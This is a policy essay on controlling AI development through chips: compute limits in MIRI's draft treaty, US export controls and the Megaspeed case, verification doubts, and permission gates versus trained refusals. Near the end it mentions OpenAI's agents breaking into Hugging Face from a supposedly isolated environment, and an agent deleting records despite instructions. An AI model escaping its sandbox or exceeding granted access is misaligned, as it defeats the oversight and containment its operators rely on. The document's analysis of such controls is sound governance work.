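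The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would legally require a check of this kind for exported chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's demands "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could meet those demands, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia hasn't confirmed this, but its announcement two weeks later supports Foster's account, at least for chips in large data centres.

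The bill may still be weak in practice. In the version a House committee passed in March 2026, the Commerce Department has up to a year to impose the requirement and can choose the method, which may be only a "periodic" inspection. Rehman (2026) argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that inspections should be random or at very short notice, because a site that knows when inspectors are coming can prepare. Rehman has no legal training, but nuclear inspectors make unannounced visits for the same reason.

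A training limit caps the total number of computing operations that go into a model. Inspectors could estimate the total from the hardware:

operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × share of peak speed achieved × seconds

Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ simple (8-bit) operations per second. At an average of half that speed, 100 H100s would do about 10²⁴ operations in 117 days. California and the European Union use the total number of operations in training to decide which developers have extra duties, but neither forbids training above a given total.

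The hardest step is verifying what chips are doing. The chips could keep tamper-proof records of their work, and inspectors could repeat small parts of it to see whether the results matched. Inspectors could check a random sample of chips. If a forbidden training run used 1% of the chips at a site, a sample of 300 would include at least one of those chips about 95% of the time. But this works only if the records are accurate and the inspectors know about the site, and no government runs such a system today.

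### The MIRI draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American non-profit whose leaders expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone if companies build it with methods like today's. Four of its researchers drafted a treaty that would use all these controls to stop anyone, possibly for decades, from building superintelligence until they could do so safely (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*).

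The agreement would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, while smaller ones would need neither. People could keep using existing AI. The upper limit is strict by present standards. The researchers estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times that much computing. The table compares the limits with those in current law and shows how long 758 H100s would take to reach each at half their peak speed.

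| Operations | What happens above this level | Time on 758 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | MIRI draft requires approval and monitoring | 4 hours |
| 10²⁴ | MIRI draft forbids training | 15 days |
| 10²⁵ | EU presumes systemic risk | 5 months |
| 10²⁶ | California's SB 53 applies to the developer | 4 years |

A limit on computing operations becomes less effective as algorithms improve, because developers can get more capable models from the same amount of computing. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Officials would police this ban through interviews and whistleblowers. The ban relies less on built-in constraints than any other part of the plan, since researchers can discuss forbidden ideas without special equipment.

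To verify the limits on training, intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would first locate existing chips using sales records, compulsory reports, electricity use, tips and inspections. Governments would move these chips into monitored facilities and track new ones from the factory. Inspectors would then check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. The United States and China could each monitor the other with its own intelligence services, so neither would have to trust an international inspectorate.

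The United States and China would both have to take part. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both might last a couple of years before someone elsewhere did. The two countries would therefore lead a coalition and press the rest of the world to join. A country that refused or cheated would face export controls, sanctions and visa bans. If those failed, the coalition would "disrupt" that country's development of superintelligence. "Disrupt" could cover anything from cyber operations to military force.

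For a small country, this would be enforcement, because outsiders would detect a breach and respond without its consent. But the United States and China would both sit on the council that governs the agreement, with no higher authority over them. If China cheated, the main consequence would be that the United States found out and resumed its own development. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of rival firms, that kind of threat can sustain a slowdown if each side detects cheating quickly enough, so the agreement would depend heavily on how soon inspectors noticed a forbidden run.

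The researchers think their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but they acknowledge that the political will does not exist. Whether the plan is worthwhile depends mostly on how likely one thinks extinction is. They argue that even a 10% chance would justify stopping, since regulators of nuclear power and other industries impose strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. Someone who thinks the chance is far below 10%, or who expects developers to solve the control problem in time, has much less reason to accept a halt that could last decades.

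### Chip export controls in practice

Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to export many advanced chips to China. These controls aim to preserve an American military and economic lead rather than to prevent AI catastrophes, but they are the best available test of how well governments can control chips. They are binding, carry penalties and apply to a product that officials can count.

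Chinese companies still got around the export controls, partly through a gap in the rules. In October 2023 the Commerce Department banned the export of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" with headquarters in China. The department did not say whether that included a data centre in Malaysia that kept the chips and rented out their computing power to a Chinese company. Southeast Asian countries soon became some of the largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The renting suggests that the controls had some effect, since Chinese companies would have had less reason to rent abroad if they could easily buy the chips at home.

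The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, addressed rentals in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies getting around the limits on physical shipments. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad that they know will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in Macau, or in China, Russia, Iran or any of 19 other countries under American arms embargoes. According to the National Law Review, the threshold is equivalent to 758 H100s, the number used in the table above.

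Under the new rule, a chip seller must find out who its customers' customers are and who owns them. If a data centre will not provide this information, the government presumes that the seller knew about the forbidden use unless the seller can resolve the doubt. The rule also covers chips already installed abroad if an operator later changes how it uses them, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators that already provide computing covered by the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now also need licences, with an exception for American companies.

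The new rule doesn't cover computing rented from data centres inside the United States. A company that rented just under 758 H100s could still train a model to MIRI's limit in about 15 days. In the rule, BIS also removed the export control on the weights of advanced AI models, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes, although the government had said it would not enforce that control.

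The rule may also be open to challenge in court. BIS had earlier advised companies that its regulations did not cover providing computing power, which it considered a service, and had supported a bill to give it authority to regulate it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this as a sign that BIS believed it needed a new law. BIS now says that some rentals have been illegal since 2023. If companies could not tell for three years whether they were breaking the rule, it is hard to call it well enforced, however large the penalties.

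### Megaspeed

Slow enforcement can also let chips through. In 2024, American authorities began investigating Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore that was a major Nvidia customer, over possible export control violations. In May 2025 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its sales records, and the next month Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list, according to a government statement reported in Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). The department did not add Megaspeed to the Entity List, its public blacklist, until 23 November 2026. Suppliers now need licences to send the company anything covered by American export controls, and officials will normally refuse them.

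The U.S. government has not shown that Megaspeed diverted chips to China. Officials cited only a "significant risk" that the company was or would become involved in diversion, according to the listing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. RTTNews' *U.S. Blacklists Megaspeed In Nvidia Chip Probe* (2026) reports that American officials also suspect a former Megaspeed executive of working for Chinese intelligence, but that Reuters could not verify this and China rejects it.

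If the suspicion is right, the listing came at least 22 months after the investigation began. Nvidia's private listing came 17 months earlier, but only after federal investigators had asked for Nvidia's records, so the threat of enforcement probably contributed to what might look like a success for self-regulation. Lau and colleagues report that Commerce agents had been investigating for months when Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then moved to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure.

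The listing also came only after weeks of public scandal over Megaspeed's links with Nvidia's chief executive. Senator Pete Ricketts had by then proposed a bill to force a decision within 30 days, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. The scope of the listing is disputed. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, pointed out that it lacks the usual footnote covering foreign-made goods that contain American technology. BIS replied that exporting advanced AI chips to Megaspeed is now illegal wherever they are made.

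A government can also loosen its own controls. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. Lau and colleagues report that none had shipped by then and that Nvidia later halted its shipments. If the controls had been the only protection against a dangerous project in China, officials could lawfully have removed most of that protection by signing licences.

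Congress may soon limit that discretion. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to add the Chip Security Act and two other bills to the annual defence bill. One of those two, the AI Overwatch Act, would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for decades, so the measures will probably become law.

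None of these controls requires a safety test. An American developer can buy as many chips as it can afford. The government could use much the same licences and customer checks to make access to chips depend on safety precautions, but so far it has used them to decide which countries get the chips.

### Can anyone verify AI development?

Steven Koonin, a physicist and former US Department of Energy official, doubts in *Regulating AI Development* (2026) that hardware controls could ever contain AI development worldwide. He contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, which require rare materials and large, distinctive plants that the International Atomic Energy Agency can inspect. AI developers use published methods and commercially available chips, and a data centre that trains models looks much like one that serves advertisements. Anyone can copy a finished model in seconds. Koonin concludes that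 people could develop AI in a bedroom or a bunker.

It is an exaggeration to say that a frontier model could be trained in a bedroom. Koonin's example is a model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), which someone could train on a rented cluster without an outsider noticing. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, in the training data. With 15 trillion tokens, that is about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which would take about 2,500 H100s a month. Koonin is right that an outsider might well mistake this for weather forecasting, but the company renting out the chips would know it had a very large customer. Under the November rule, a foreign data centre can't supply that much computing to a Chinese company without a licence.

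His objection is stronger against lower limits. Scher and colleagues argue that verification is practical because frontier development takes thousands of chips, but 100 H100s could reach their 10²⁴ limit in four months. Those chips fit into 13 ordinary AI servers, which would be much easier to hide than a frontier data centre. The limit has to be low for the plan to work, but a lower limit means inspectors have to find more small sites. Better algorithms make the problem worse. If the computing needed for a given capability halved every year, a project that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 300 in five years.

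Koonin also expects governments to cheat when restraint becomes burdensome. He points to climate agreements, whose results have fallen far short of their targets, and thinks the temptation would be greater with AI because it also brings military power. He argues that democracies would comply publicly, while authoritarian states could choose whether to comply. The MIRI plan partly addresses this by having each power inspect the other, and both would lose if an uncontrolled system escaped. Koonin reports that the historian Niall Ferguson, who wrote a companion paper, also for the Hoover Institution at Stanford, supports a deal between the United States and China based on AI arms control. Neither view has been tested, because the two governments have never agreed to limit training.

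Koonin accepts some forms of control. He would require developers in the United States to keep detailed records of capabilities and incidents for a government body that could demand precautions. Internationally, he favours narrow agreements on uses with few benefits to give up, such as designing biological weapons with AI. Screening orders for synthetic DNA is a good model for these agreements, since people who want to make a dangerous virus may need to buy its genetic sequence from a company that can check it.

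He warns that a developer could escape domestic supervision by moving abroad. That would be harder than he suggests, because the developer would still need chips, and American export controls apply to those chips anywhere in the world. But the controls would first have to include safety conditions, and they would lose much of their power if another country learned to make equally good chips.

### Privacy, innovation and concentrated power

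Hardware controls would give officials and chipmakers a lot of information about other people's business. Sellers must now ask who rents computing from their customers, and inspectors who check a training run might learn how a company builds its models. Scher and colleagues list leaked secrets among the drawbacks of their own plan. A location check is less intrusive because it can work without revealing what a chip is calculating. The MIRI limits would also leave small users alone, since a single H100 could run for nearly four months before its owner needed approval.

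Satellite export controls are a precedent for the innovation objection. In 1998 Congress put commercial communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles, after reports that American companies had helped China improve its rockets. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts. A former congressman who voted for the measure argues in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that chip controls are having the same effect. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

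Huawei's growth is weak evidence about the effect of the controls, because China had been trying to build its own chip industry for years before the controls began, and demand for AI chips was rising everywhere. The satellite example should still worry supporters of hardware controls. If the United States uses its control over chips for trade and military advantage, other countries have more reason to develop chips it can't control. It may then lose that control before anyone can use it to enforce a safety agreement.

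Whoever controls the chips would also have power over everyone who needs them. A government could use that power to favour friendly companies or shut down those that criticise it. The MIRI agreement would begin with two governments in charge, and its designers admit that it creates some paths to authoritarian rule, though they think the present race is more likely to lead there. Legislators could reduce the danger by requiring courts to review refusals, or by splitting the power to switch off a data centre between several bodies. Those safeguards would also slow down efforts to stop a dangerous training run.

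### Instructions and permissions

The distinction between guidance and structural constraints also applies to AI systems themselves. Suppose a company tells an AI agent never to delete customer records. If the agent obeys 99.9% of the time and has 10,000 occasions to delete a record, it will delete about ten. If the company instead gives the agent read-only access, the agent cannot delete any records, however it interprets its instructions.

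In *The Two Boundaries*, McCann (2026) argues that developers rely far too much on instructions and training. One boundary surrounds everything a system can do, and the other surrounds everything its rules cover. If a system can do things that no rule covers, it can cause harm without breaking a rule. McCann calls rules about things the system is unable to do "theater" because they prevent nothing.

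His main claim is that behavioural methods, such as training a model to refuse or filtering what it writes, cannot guarantee which actions the model takes. He bases this on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in computer science. It states that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

No checker can always tell whether a program will ever delete a file. Someone could write a program that runs a calculation involving no files, then deletes a file if the calculation finishes. A checker that was always right would therefore reveal whether the calculation finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can work this out for every calculation.

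McCann instead proposes separating deciding from acting. The AI system could not directly send a message or change a file. It could only submit a request to a separate program, which would check the system's permissions and then carry out or refuse the request. This program would not need to predict what the AI will do, because it would only check each request it receives. Operating systems already handle ordinary software in much the same way.

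The theorem proves less about real AI systems than McCann's argument may suggest. It rules out a checker that works for every program, but engineers can still prove properties of particular programs, and a cautious filter can block whatever it cannot verify. McCann accepts that several imperfect safeguards together may be safe enough for many purposes. A simpler reason to doubt that training can guarantee behaviour is that developers can test a model in only a small share of the situations it will meet, and they cannot yet tell from its weights what it will do in the rest.

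Permissions have limits too. A permission check can confirm that an agent is allowed to send emails, but it cannot easily detect whether a particular email is part of a fraud. That requires a judgement about the email's meaning, which is as uncertain as a filter's. The most useful agents also need broad permissions. Engineers can also be wrong about what a system can reach. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from an environment the company thought was isolated.

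McCann acknowledges that even a gate that worked perfectly would enforce a bad policy as reliably as a good one. If a company allowed an agent to start training runs without approval, the gate would let every run through. Since a company can change its own agent's permissions, an outside body would have to control the most important ones, such as permission to start a very large training run.

That body could also choose the wrong limit. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much computing it takes to produce a dangerous model. Even if chips perfectly enforced a limit of 10²⁶ operations, developers could still train dangerous models if 10²⁵ operations were enough.
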